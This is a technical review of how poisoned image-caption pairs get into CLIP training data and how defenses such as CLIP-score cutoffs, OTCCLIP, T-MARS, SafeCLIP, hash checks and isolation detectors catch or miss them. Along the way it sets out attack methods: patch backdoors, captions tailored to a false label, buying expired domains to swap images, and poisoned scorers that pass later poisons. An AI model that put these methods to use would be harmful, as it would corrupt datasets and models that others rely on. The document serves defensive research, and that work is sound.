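CLIP represents the whole image with one embedding and the whole caption with another. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the defense OTCCLIP, argue that these embeddings mostly reflect the main content, so a cutoff can miss a small mismatch between the image and caption.

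OTCCLIP compares the parts instead. It splits the image into patches and the caption into words or pieces of words. For each patch *u* and word *v* it computes a cost $C_{uv}$, equal to one minus their similarity. Then it finds the cheapest way to match patches with words, a calculation known as optimal transport:

$$M=\min_{T}\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}C_{uv}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_v T_{uv}=k_u,\quad \sum_u T_{uv}=q_v,\quad T_{uv}\ge 0$$

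Here $T_{uv}$ is how much of patch *u* goes to word *v*. The constraints give each patch a fixed weight $k_u$ and each word a fixed weight $q_v$, so a word that fits nothing in the picture still has to go somewhere and raises the total. (The paper adds a smoothing term that makes *M* faster to compute.)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that only two words in the caption matter, with equal weight. "Grass" has a mismatch score of 0.1 with the grass in the image, and "dog" has a score of 0.6 with the cat, where "cat" would have scored 0.1. The false caption then has an overall score of 0.35, compared with 0.10 for the true one. The example also illustrates a limit of the method. If the caption has ten words of equal weight and one is false, the difference shrinks from 0.25 to 0.05, because *M* is a single number for the whole pair.

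Zhang's group used this comparison during training to give images new captions from a pool of 10,000. Attacks on single photos succeeded 69–94% of the time against undefended models, depending on the dataset, and 0–6% with OTCCLIP. When the group replaced the detailed comparison with ordinary CLIP similarity, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 12.5%.

This is weak evidence that the detailed comparison matters. All the success rates for this attack are multiples of 6.25%, which suggests 16 target photos, so a rate of 12.5% would mean the attack succeeded on two of them. The poisons were also plain mismatches that paired random photos with captions about a random wrong class. An ordinary cutoff catches most poisons of that kind, so the experiment doesn't show how either method handles a partly false caption. OTCCLIP also takes more computing power, which Zhang and colleagues list as a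 limitation for large datasets.

A partly false caption that passes the cutoff can still influence training. The cutoff tests a pair's absolute score, but CLIP's loss depends on how that pair compares with the others in its batch. Suppose that the false caption scores 0.29 with the cat photo, and that another caption in the batch, about a real cat, scores 0.32 with it. If the model in training gives similar scores and has a temperature of 0.01, the probability that it assigns to the false caption is at most

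$$\frac{1}{1+e^{(0.32-0.29)/0.01}}\approx 5\%$$

The pair passes LAION's cutoff of 0.28, yet training still pulls the photo toward the false caption with at least 95% of full force.

### Captions printed on the image

CLIP can also give a false pair a high score because the caption's words appear in the picture. Maini and colleagues sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand according to what connected the image with the caption:

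| What matches the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The picture, with no text in it | 46.7% |
| The picture, with unrelated text in it | 9.8% |
| Both the picture and the text in it | 19.1% |
| Only the text in the image | 20.7% |
| Nothing | 3.7% |

About 40% of LAION's images contain text that matches the caption, and in half of those the text is the only match. Many are book covers. These pairs are not poisons, but they passed LAION's CLIP-score cutoff, so a cat photo with a false caption printed across it would have a good chance of passing too.

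Pairs whose captions are printed on unrelated pictures can harm a model. Maini's group made such pairs and added them to a training set of 180,000 pairs. Per added pair, they lowered accuracy on ten common classes about as much as random mismatches did (−0.89 and −0.80, respectively, on the paper's scale). Pairs with a matching picture scored +0.23 to +0.27.

However, a drop in general accuracy doesn't show that a targeted attack would work. When the caption is printed on the image, the model can learn to match the pair by reading the words instead of associating cats with dogs. A model that already reads well would match the pair confidently, so the loss would change it little. Printed captions may therefore pass a cutoff more easily but do less to make a model misclassify photos without text. This trade-off is inferred from the loss rather than measured.

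T-MARS, a filter proposed by Maini and colleagues, covers text in the image with the average color of the surrounding pixels before scoring, so the cat photo once again doesn't match its caption. T-MARS only has to locate the text, not read it, so it needs about a tenth of the computation of filters that recognize the words.

On the 500 hand-sorted pairs, with the cutoff set to drop half, T-MARS removed 95 of the 103 pairs in which only the text in the image matched the caption. It also removed 76 of the 234 pairs with a matching picture and no text, and 50 of the 96 in which both the picture and the text matched. If the text-only matches stand in for poisons, T-MARS caught 92% of the poisons and removed about 38% of the clean pairs in the other two groups.

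The model improves with T-MARS, even though losing that many clean pairs would normally hurt it, especially after LAION's own cutoff. On a DataComp pool of 128 million pairs, T-MARS reached an ImageNet accuracy of 33.0%, compared with 27.3% for the top 30% by CLIP score. The average over DataComp's tests rose from 32.8% to 36.1%. A builder could adopt T-MARS for accuracy alone and might also gain some protection against printed captions.

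### Captions tailored to the false label

Yao and colleagues raised the success rate of their single-photo attack from about 65% to more than 90% by using better captions. Their method, ToxicTextCLIP, matches the caption's background details to the false label, not to the photo. For a cat photo that the attacker wants the model to classify as a dog, it selects captions whose other details also suggest dogs. These captions could well have lower CLIP scores with the cat photo than ordinary captions about dogs, so they may not pass a cutoff more easily.

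The nearest thing to a test of this is the paper's comparison of three defenses, two of which use the similarity between images and text. During training, RoCLIP matches images with the most similar captions in a pool instead of their own. SafeCLIP uses similarity to separate safe pairs from risky ones. CleanCLIP doesn't screen pairs at all, but fine-tunes the finished model on clean data. The table shows attack success on a million pairs from CC3M:

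| Defense | Plain swapped captions | Tailored captions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 95.8% |
| RoCLIP | 33.3% | 70.8% |
| CleanCLIP | 45.8% | 75.0% |
| SafeCLIP | 25.0% | 64.2% |

(The attack had 24 target photos, and 64.2% of 24 isn't a whole number, so that figure is either an average over several runs or a mistake.)

SafeCLIP is the closest of the three to a cutoff, and it stopped plain swaps much better than it stopped tailored captions. But the tailored captions also worked better with no defense, so this doesn't show that they had higher scores. Each one that got through may have had more effect. Also, RoCLIP and SafeCLIP measure similarity with the model that is being trained on the poisons, while a dataset builder would normally use a separate scorer.

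The tailored captions are probably harder to catch with filters that look only at text. Their average perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, was 409, compared with 755 for the original web captions, so a filter that drops garbled text would tend to keep them. Yao and colleagues suggest checking whether the image shows the details that the caption mentions. That should work well here if the details fit the false label but not the photo.

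### Images replaced after scoring

LAION and DataComp list web addresses instead of storing images, so an address may return a different image by the time someone downloads the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this, because the dataset's builder and its users get different versions of the data.

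Carlini and colleagues studied what an attacker could do with expired domains. When the owner of a website stops paying for its domain name, someone else can buy the name and choose what its addresses return. In 2023, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M for $60. That is more than the $10 that Huang and colleagues quoted from earlier work on expired domains, but still unlikely to deter an attacker. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of their domains had expired. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

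The original cutoff does not stop this. Suppose an address once returned a photo of a dog, and the builder listed it with the caption "a dog on the grass". The pair scored well, so it stayed in the dataset. If the domain's new owner replaces the photo with one of a cat, everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets a mismatched pair. A cutoff would normally catch most pairs like that, but this one catches none because the scoring happened before the swap.

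The attacker can't change the captions, which limits the damage. An attacker who controls 0.01% of LAION-400M has about 41,000 images. If one caption in a thousand mentions dogs, as in LAION-Aesthetic, only about 41 of those images have a caption that does. That might be enough to make a model misclassify a single photo, since 35 swapped captions worked about 65% of the time in a much smaller dataset. But an attack on an image generator seems to need about 1,000 crude mismatches. An attacker could look for domains with more suitable captions, but each image would probably cost more.

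### Hashes and rescoring

Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint computed from the file. A user's download tool can then discard any image whose hash has changed. This catches every replacement, including an optimized image whose caption still fits. It also discards images that a website has harmlessly resized, cropped or re-encoded, because those edits change the hash too. If the dataset's builder computes the hashes years after listing the image addresses, any image that someone replaced in the meantime will pass the check.

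DataComp already provides these hashes, but LAION-400M had none at the time of the $60 estimate. Six of the ten datasets in the study have since adopted the recommended checks, and Carlini's team supplied patches for the most popular download tool. The team didn't name the six in its account of these changes, so anyone using LAION should check that their copy of the list includes hashes and that their download tool compares them.

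A user can also recompute the CLIP scores after downloading. The cat photo would now get a low score, and recall should return to the 89–100% measured for crude mismatches. If the user applies the builder's scorer and cutoff, clean loss should be close to zero, because an unchanged image gets the same score as before and a re-encoded one should get nearly the same score.

Rescoring also takes little compute. At the speed the LAION team measured for ViT-B/32, one GPU could rescore LAION-400M in less than three days and the English part of LAION-5B in about 15.

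However, rescoring misses whatever an ordinary cutoff misses. If the domain's new owner returns an altered photo of a dog, the caption still fits and the score may stay high. The user could keep every image whose hash matches and rescore only the rest. DataComp also publishes the original scores, so the user could drop an image whose score has fallen sharply, even if it is still above the cutoff. Combining the checks this way would recover many re-encoded images, at the risk of admitting a few well-made replacements. A cautious user could instead discard every image whose hash has changed, including the harmless re-encoded ones.

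Developers avoid this problem if they download and score the images themselves, then train on those same copies. They still face poisons that were already online when they collected the data.

### Poisoning tools outside the laboratory

Shan's group released Nightshade as an app, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days. Altered images with accurate captions may therefore already be common on the web, but no one has reported how many pass the filters that dataset builders use.

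Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, come closest to answering that question. They collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and identified 3,312 actions against AI. In communities devoted to the conflict over AI, 55.8% of the actions targeted web crawling or training data, mainly through image cloaking, which alters pictures to interfere with models that train on them. Only 4.6% of all actions involved data poisoning.

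The researchers tested real curation filters on output from three tools that produce text or code, not images. Code from a service called Poison Fountain passed a public filter 93.6% of the time, almost as often as real code (95.0%), although 66.5% of the samples had defects. They also found 564 documents from deployed tools in Common Crawl, the archive from which LAION and DataComp take their pairs.

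These results show that people are deploying such tools and that crawlers collect the output. We can't use them to estimate how many altered images would pass a CLIP-score cutoff, because the filters mostly checked a document's format, while a cutoff compares the image with its caption. For Nightshade images, the best available figure is the 47% recall that its own developers measured.

An altered image that passes the cutoff may still fail as a poison. *Anti-AI in the Wild* cites later research in which simple processing, such as upscaling, weakened protective changes to images. Developers often resize images before training, which may weaken some of the poisons a cutoff misses.

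## What if the scoring model is itself poisoned?

If a scorer learned a false association from poisons in its own training data, it will tend to score new pairs with the same association highly, and the cutoff will keep them. It should still catch unrelated poisons. No published experiment appears to have poisoned a scorer, filtered a pool with it and measured recall, so we don't know how much protection is lost. But the indirect evidence for the mechanism is good, and at least one public CLIP model seems to have learned such an association by accident.

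### How a poison can get its successors through

CLIP's training raises the similarity of every pair in the dataset, whether or not the caption fits the image. Suppose an attacker posts 2,700 images that carry a small patch and have captions about dogs. If a builder filters a crawl with a clean scorer that catches 89% of the poisoned pairs, about 300 survive. That can be enough for a backdoor, so a new CLIP model trained on the filtered data may well match the patch with the word "dog".

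Another builder now uses the new model to score the next crawl. The 2,700 pairs are probably still online, and the new model gives them high scores, so more of them pass the cutoff than before. A third model trained on the resulting dataset can have a stronger backdoor.

*Better Safe than Sorry* provides the most direct evidence that scores change this way. After one ordinary epoch of CLIP training on data with 0.01% poisons, poisoned pairs had much the same similarity distribution as clean pairs. That model had trained on the pairs it scored, whereas the second builder's scorer would also score new images with the patch. A successful backdoor works on new images too, so those pairs should also score well, but this is an inference.

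If poisons score like clean pairs, the cutoff does no better than discarding pairs at random. A top-30% rule would let through about 810 of the 2,700 patched pairs instead of 300.

Some data from Huang and colleagues suggest that the signal may not disappear completely. They tested a detector that flags the pairs with the lowest training loss, averaged over the first ten epochs. For ten attacks on a ResNet-50, a common image encoder, its AUROC ranged from 28% to 64%, where 50% is chance. The AUROC was 28% for the patch backdoor, which means those poisons usually had a higher loss than clean pairs. The loss isn't the CLIP score, and the average includes epochs before the model had fully learned the poison, so these results don't show how a finished model would score the poisoned pairs.

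The missing experiment would take fairly little compute. Huang's team trained each poisoned model in about 100 GPU-hours. A researcher could use one of those models to score new patched images with captions about the attacker's label, then compare its recall with a clean scorer's at the same clean loss.

### The scorer should still catch other poisons

A scorer poisoned to match a patch with "dog" should still give a low score to an unpatched cat photo captioned "a dog on the grass". If the poisons targeted one photo, the scorer should misjudge only that photo and close copies of it. An attack on a whole concept would do more damage, because a scorer trained on many aeroplane photos with captions about sheep would probably pass most new pairs of that kind, whoever posted them.

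Huang's results suggest that poisoning leaves the rest of the model intact. The team's poisoned ResNet-50 models classified 16–17% of ImageNet photos correctly, about the same as models they retrained after filtering out most of the poisons. The accuracy is low because 2.3 million pairs is a small training set for CLIP. Since poisoning barely changes accuracy, an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal it.

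Timing makes the attack harder. The first poisoned pairs have to reach the training data of a model that a dataset builder later picks as a scorer, and the later pairs have to use the same trigger or false association. An attacker who poisons only the current crawl gets no help from the scorer unless it was trained on that crawl too.

An attacker could also publish a backdoored CLIP model and hope that builders download it. Huang and colleagues treat this as a different kind of attack, because the attacker controls the training run and doesn't have to poison anyone else's data. Builders can reduce the risk by getting a scorer's weights from its original publisher.

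### Choosing a scorer by its training data

A scorer trained on the pool it is supposed to filter is the worst choice, because any poison in the pool may already have changed its scores. A model trained on an earlier web scrape is safer because it can't have learned from poisons posted later. But it may have learned from older ones that are still online and will appear in the new crawl.

OpenAI's 2021 CLIP models, which LAION and DataComp used, belong to this second group. They predate the attacks that researchers later designed for CLIP, so they are unlikely to contain those particular backdoors. Accidental associations are harder to rule out. As Hong and colleagues note, OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs that it has not released, so outsiders can't search the data for suspicious repetition. The weights are public, so researchers can look for hidden triggers, but attackers can also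 test their pairs before posting them.

Switching to an open model doesn't give a builder a fully independent scorer. Researchers have trained open versions of CLIP on LAION, a dataset filtered with OpenAI's CLIP. Any poisoned pairs that passed this filter could have influenced the open models.

Builders could in principle repeat this cycle, using each new model to filter the next dataset. *Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2023) considered this as a way to improve quality and found that it doesn't seem to work. A CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet did not predict how well it filtered, so a more accurate new model would not necessarily be a better filter. A model with 30% lower accuracy than OpenAI's could filter just as well.

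The third option is a scorer trained on pairs that people have checked. Fang's team trained one on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions. They compared scorers by filtering DataComp's pool of 1.28 billion pairs and training a new model on what remained:

| Scorer | ImageNet accuracy of the new model | Average over 38 tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ViT-B/32 | 57.8% | 0.527 |
| Trained on public caption collections | 59.1% | 0.532 |
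| Trained on verified captions, from scratch | 67.4% | 0.548 |
| Trained on verified captions, starting from OpenAI's weights | 67.8% | 0.560 |

The team also fine-tuned the last two scorers on COCO, Flickr30k and ImageNet, which accounts for part of their lead, especially on ImageNet.

The best scorer started from OpenAI's weights, so it may have inherited associations from OpenAI's unpublished data. Further training on verified pairs might weaken them, but nobody has tested that. Training a scorer from scratch avoids the problem and lowers accuracy only slightly, as the third row shows. The verified dataset isn't public, however, so other builders would have to make their own.

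Fang's team trained the public version of their filtering model on CC3M, CC12M and 15 million Shutterstock pairs. CC3M and CC12M come from the web, and Huang's group later found an accidental backdoor in CC3M, so using the public version doesn't rule out a backdoor in the scoring model.

Another of Fang's experiments gives builders a reason to use verified data even if they aren't worried about attackers. The team took 10 million pairs from CC12M, replaced part of them with raw web pairs and trained scorers on the mixtures. Even a small share of raw data made a scorer much worse at filtering, although its own ImageNet accuracy fell only gradually. (The paper calls this data "poisoned", but it means ordinary unfiltered pairs, not an attack.)

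Checking 10 million pairs by hand at ten seconds each would take one person about 14 years, or a team of 14 about a year. A large company could afford that. The reviewers would catch plainly false captions, but they would approve an altered photo whose caption looked right.

### Birthday cakes as an accidental backdoor

Huang and colleagues found the accidental backdoor while looking for unusual images in CC3M. They ranked the images by how isolated their embeddings were and inspected the most isolated ones by hand. Among these were similar pictures that shared the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon", which appeared 798 times, or in about 0.03% of the dataset. The team's own patch backdoor worked every time when a third as much of the dataset was poisoned.

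To find out whether models had learned an unusually strong association, the team searched for a pattern Δ that would make any photo match the caption. They blended it into a photo *x* through a mask *m*, whose values between 0 and 1 set how much of the pattern shows at each point:

$$x'=m\odot\Delta+(1-m)\odot x$$

The search adjusted both Δ and *m* to bring the blended image's embedding close to the caption's, with a penalty for large or uneven masks. The resulting pattern worked on 92.4% of ImageNet test photos when tested on the team's own CC3M model. The same method produced a pattern that worked on 98.9% for a public OpenCLIP ResNet-50 model trained on CC12M.

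A carefully chosen pattern can often fool a model even without a backdoor, so the team ran the search twice more with "a photo of great white shark" as the caption. Those patterns worked on only 45% and 13% of photos. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the birthday-cake search started from a picture of a cake and the shark searches started from random values. That difference may explain some of the cake pattern's success. Also, a photo with a cake blended into it partly shows a cake, so a model that detects one is not entirely wrong.

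The captions also seem to describe the images accurately, so a clean scorer would probably keep the pairs. The finding therefore doesn't show that a public model would pass mismatched poisons. It does suggest that a few hundred repetitive pairs can leave a strong association in a public model without anyone planning or noticing it.

Once someone has identified such an association, it is fairly easy to remove. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* describes a similar fix for CLIP's habit of matching captions with words printed in the image. The researchers used text-recognition software to remove every LAION image with detected text, then kept pairs with a CLIP score above 0.3, applied an image-quality filter and removed duplicates. A new CLIP model trained on the remaining 107 million pairs performed well and did not have the same bias. The CLIP score could not have removed that bias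 by itself, but the text detector didn't depend on that score. An attacker's trigger is harder to remove this way because defenders don't know what to look for.

### SafeCLIP scores pairs before the model learns the poison

SafeCLIP, the defense from *Better Safe than Sorry*, does not need a clean scorer. It scores the pairs with the model that is about to be trained, before that model has learned much from them.

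SafeCLIP starts by training the image encoder and the text encoder separately for five epochs. This moves similar images closer together, and similar captions too, but doesn't yet match images to captions. If a cat photo is captioned "a dog on the grass", the photo moves towards other cat photos and the caption moves towards other captions about dogs. SafeCLIP matches each item with its nearest neighbor in a random pool, rather than with an altered copy of itself, to keep copies of a poisoned image from forming a tight cluster.

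SafeCLIP next trains the model for one pass over all the pairs, using the usual CLIP loss at a hundredth of the normal learning rate. This links large groups, such as cat photos and cat captions, but barely affects the few pairs that contradict them. SafeCLIP then computes every pair's similarity and fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the results. A pair goes into the safe set if it has more than a 90% probability of belonging to the higher-scoring distribution.

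The single pass has to train the model only lightly. In one experiment, 12.3% of the poisons ended up in the safe set without the pass, 0.09% with it, and 6.8% after a second pass at the same low learning rate. A little more training on the suspect pairs made the scores much less useful, which is further evidence of the circularity.

On a million pairs from CC3M, the reported poison rate fell from 0.05% to 0.000375% in the safe set, which held only 11.4% of the data. The published rates seem to divide by the size of the whole dataset rather than the safe set, though. For the 80,000 pairs of COCO, that reading gives 2, 9 and 17 surviving poisons at three settings, while dividing by the safe set would give 0.2, 3.8 and 10.7. If the same applies to CC3M, the results for the 500 planted poisons were:

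| Probability required | Share of data judged safe | Poisons judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.8% | 0 |
| 90% | 11.4% | about 4 |
| 70% | 29.0% | about 31 |
| 50% | 45.2% | about 63 |

At the 90% setting, the poison rate within the safe set would then be about 0.003%. That is roughly 15 times lower than in the full dataset, not 130 times. (The survival rate of 4 in 500 is still higher than the 0.09% in the earlier experiment, perhaps because the two used different data.)

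A clean scorer can catch poisons while setting aside much less data. In the CC3M tests by Li and colleagues, a cutoff caught nearly all the crude poisons and removed about 5% of the clean pairs, while SafeCLIP initially sets aside nearly 90% of the data to catch a similar share.

The defense can start with a small safe set because it still uses the remaining pairs. It trains on their images and captions separately, so the model doesn't learn to link a poisoned photo with its false caption. After each epoch, it recomputes the similarities and adds another 1% of the data to the safe set, which contained 80% of the million pairs after 64 epochs. Training takes about 30% longer than usual, and accuracy is about the same as without the defense. When the researchers left out the separate training on the remaining pairs, the single-photo attack worked on 2 of their 16 photos (12.5%).

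SafeCLIP assumes that poisoned pairs are rare and that the image and caption in each one belong to clearly different groups. The paper reports that SafeCLIP could not separate most poisoned pairs when they made up 0.5% of the data, though a small set of clean pairs might help. With the usual settings and a 0.05% poison rate, it reduced the number of successful single-photo attacks from 15 of 16 to none.

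Huang's group got much worse results when they tested it on CC3M:

| Attack | Success with no defense | Success with SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor | 100% | 0% |
| Patch backdoor with true captions | 95% | 20% |
| Color filter as trigger | 79% | 55% |
| Faint image blended in as trigger | 76% | 54% |
| Single photo | 100% | 100% |

The last row, which appears to contradict the original paper, seems to rest on one photo with about 230 captions. If the original experiments divided the poisons evenly among their 16 photos, each photo had about 30 captions in the million-pair test and 95 in the full CC3M test. More copies of one photo can form a tighter cluster, which could explain why the defense failed. When the original researchers doubled the poison rate on a million pairs, the attack worked on one of the 16 photos. Yao and colleagues also had some success against SafeCLIP, even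 with plain caption swaps. SafeCLIP therefore looks like a reasonable fallback for a developer without a trustworthy scorer, but not a substitute for one.

### Using several scorers

A builder who doesn't fully trust any one scorer could require each pair to pass two. A poisoned pair would then get through only if both scorers rated it highly, whether because they had learned the association or by chance. If each scorer independently had a 10% chance of having learned the association, there would be a 1% chance that both had.

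Two scoring models probably aren't independent. If they were trained on the same part of the web, they may have learned from the same poisons, and a model trained on LAION depends indirectly on OpenAI's CLIP. For example, models from two different groups, trained on CC3M and CC12M, both seem to have learned the birthday cake poison. A more useful pair would be OpenAI's CLIP and a scorer trained from scratch on verified captions.

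A second scorer adds a modest amount of computation. At the speed the LAION team measured for ViT-B/32, a scorer of that size would take about 82 GPU-days to score DataComp's pool of 12.8 billion pairs. Each scorer needs its own cutoff. Together, the two would discard at least as many clean pairs as the stricter scorer would alone, and at most the sum of what each would discard alone.

Fang and colleagues found that combining models increased the computation needed for filtering without improving the results. However, they measured the quality of the model trained on the filtered data, not the share of poisoned pairs removed. Nobody seems to have tested whether independent scoring models catch poisoned pairs that a compromised one would let through.

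A builder could also inspect pairs that one scoring model ranks near the top and the other near the bottom, instead of discarding them automatically. Such a pair may reveal something that only one model has learned. Most of these differences would presumably have harmless causes, such as a subject that is rare in one model's training data, so this comparison would work better for finding suspicious patterns than for filtering.

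### Rewording the caption

A backdoored scorer might match a trigger better with one particular word than with related words. If so, rewording "a dog on the grass" as "a puppy on a lawn" would lower the score of a patched cat photo more than that of a real dog photo. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a related idea in *Test-time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP*. According to Li and colleagues, the method compares an image with variants of the text that the model predicts for it.

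The method checks images that users submit to a trained model, so its results don't show how well rewording would filter a pool of training pairs. Training poisons might be harder to catch because attackers often use many different captions. A scorer that has learned to match the patch with dozens of sentences about dogs may also match it with a new one. The rewording would at least need to avoid the word "dog", since the poisons repeat it, and keep the caption's meaning, or clean pairs would score lower too.

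Scoring several paraphrases of each caption should take a moderate amount of computation, because the scorer embeds the image only once and then compares it with each short text. Writing good paraphrases for billions of messy alt-texts would be harder, partly because a name such as "Tony Perry" has no useful synonym.

### Looking for isolated pairs

The detector that Huang's team developed works on embeddings from a poisoned model. One version measures the isolation of an embedding *q* as

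$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

where $N_k(q)$ is the set of its *k* nearest neighbors and $d_k$ is the distance from a point to its *k*-th nearest neighbor. A score well above 1 means that *q* has more empty space around it than its neighbors do.

Backdoor poisons look isolated because the trigger moves their embeddings away from those of ordinary images, into a region with few other points. The detector compares each embedding with a random batch of others, which rarely contains another poison. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a batch of 1,024 pairs that includes one poison has about a 90% chance of including no others (0.9999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.90).

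The next table shows how much clean data Huang's team would have to discard to catch 95% of the poisons. The first column of results uses the similarity score from SafeCLIP's early training stage. The other two apply the formula above to embeddings from two kinds of image encoder.

| Attack | SafeCLIP's score, ResNet-50 | Isolation, ResNet-50 | Isolation, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor | 53% | 0.3% | 23% |
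| Color filter as trigger | 84% | 0.3% | 13% |
| Single photo | 60% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Patch backdoor with true captions | 98% | 11% | 79% |

On ResNet-50, isolation is far better than similarity at finding these poisons. It is much less reliable on the vision transformer, even though the patch attack used ten times as many poisons there. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any other model on what remains.

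The detector needs a model that has already trained on the suspect data. The search for isolated embeddings took Huang's team only 15 minutes on four GPUs, but the training took far longer. For a pool of billions, training the detector's model could take as much compute as training the final model, unless a smaller run on a sample were enough. A sample might contain too few poisoned pairs for the model to learn the association, and then their embeddings wouldn't look isolated.

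Li's results suggest that this is a real limitation. Their comparison includes a baseline called Detect-CLIP, which appears to be Huang's method. It caught 4.8% of the patch poisons while discarding 5% of the clean pairs, which is no better than chance, and it caught none of the single-photo poisons. Li and colleagues were testing filters for use before training, so they presumably ran it on embeddings from a model that wasn't trained on the poisons. In such embeddings, a photo with a small patch barely stands out from other photos.

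The CLIP score therefore works if the scorer has not learned the false association, while isolation works if it has. A builder could compute both from the same embeddings, dropping pairs that score low and inspecting images that look isolated. Nobody has tested this combination, and it could miss poisons if the scorer has learned the association well enough to pass them but not well enough to isolate them. Isolation was also less reliable on vision transformers, which include OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14.
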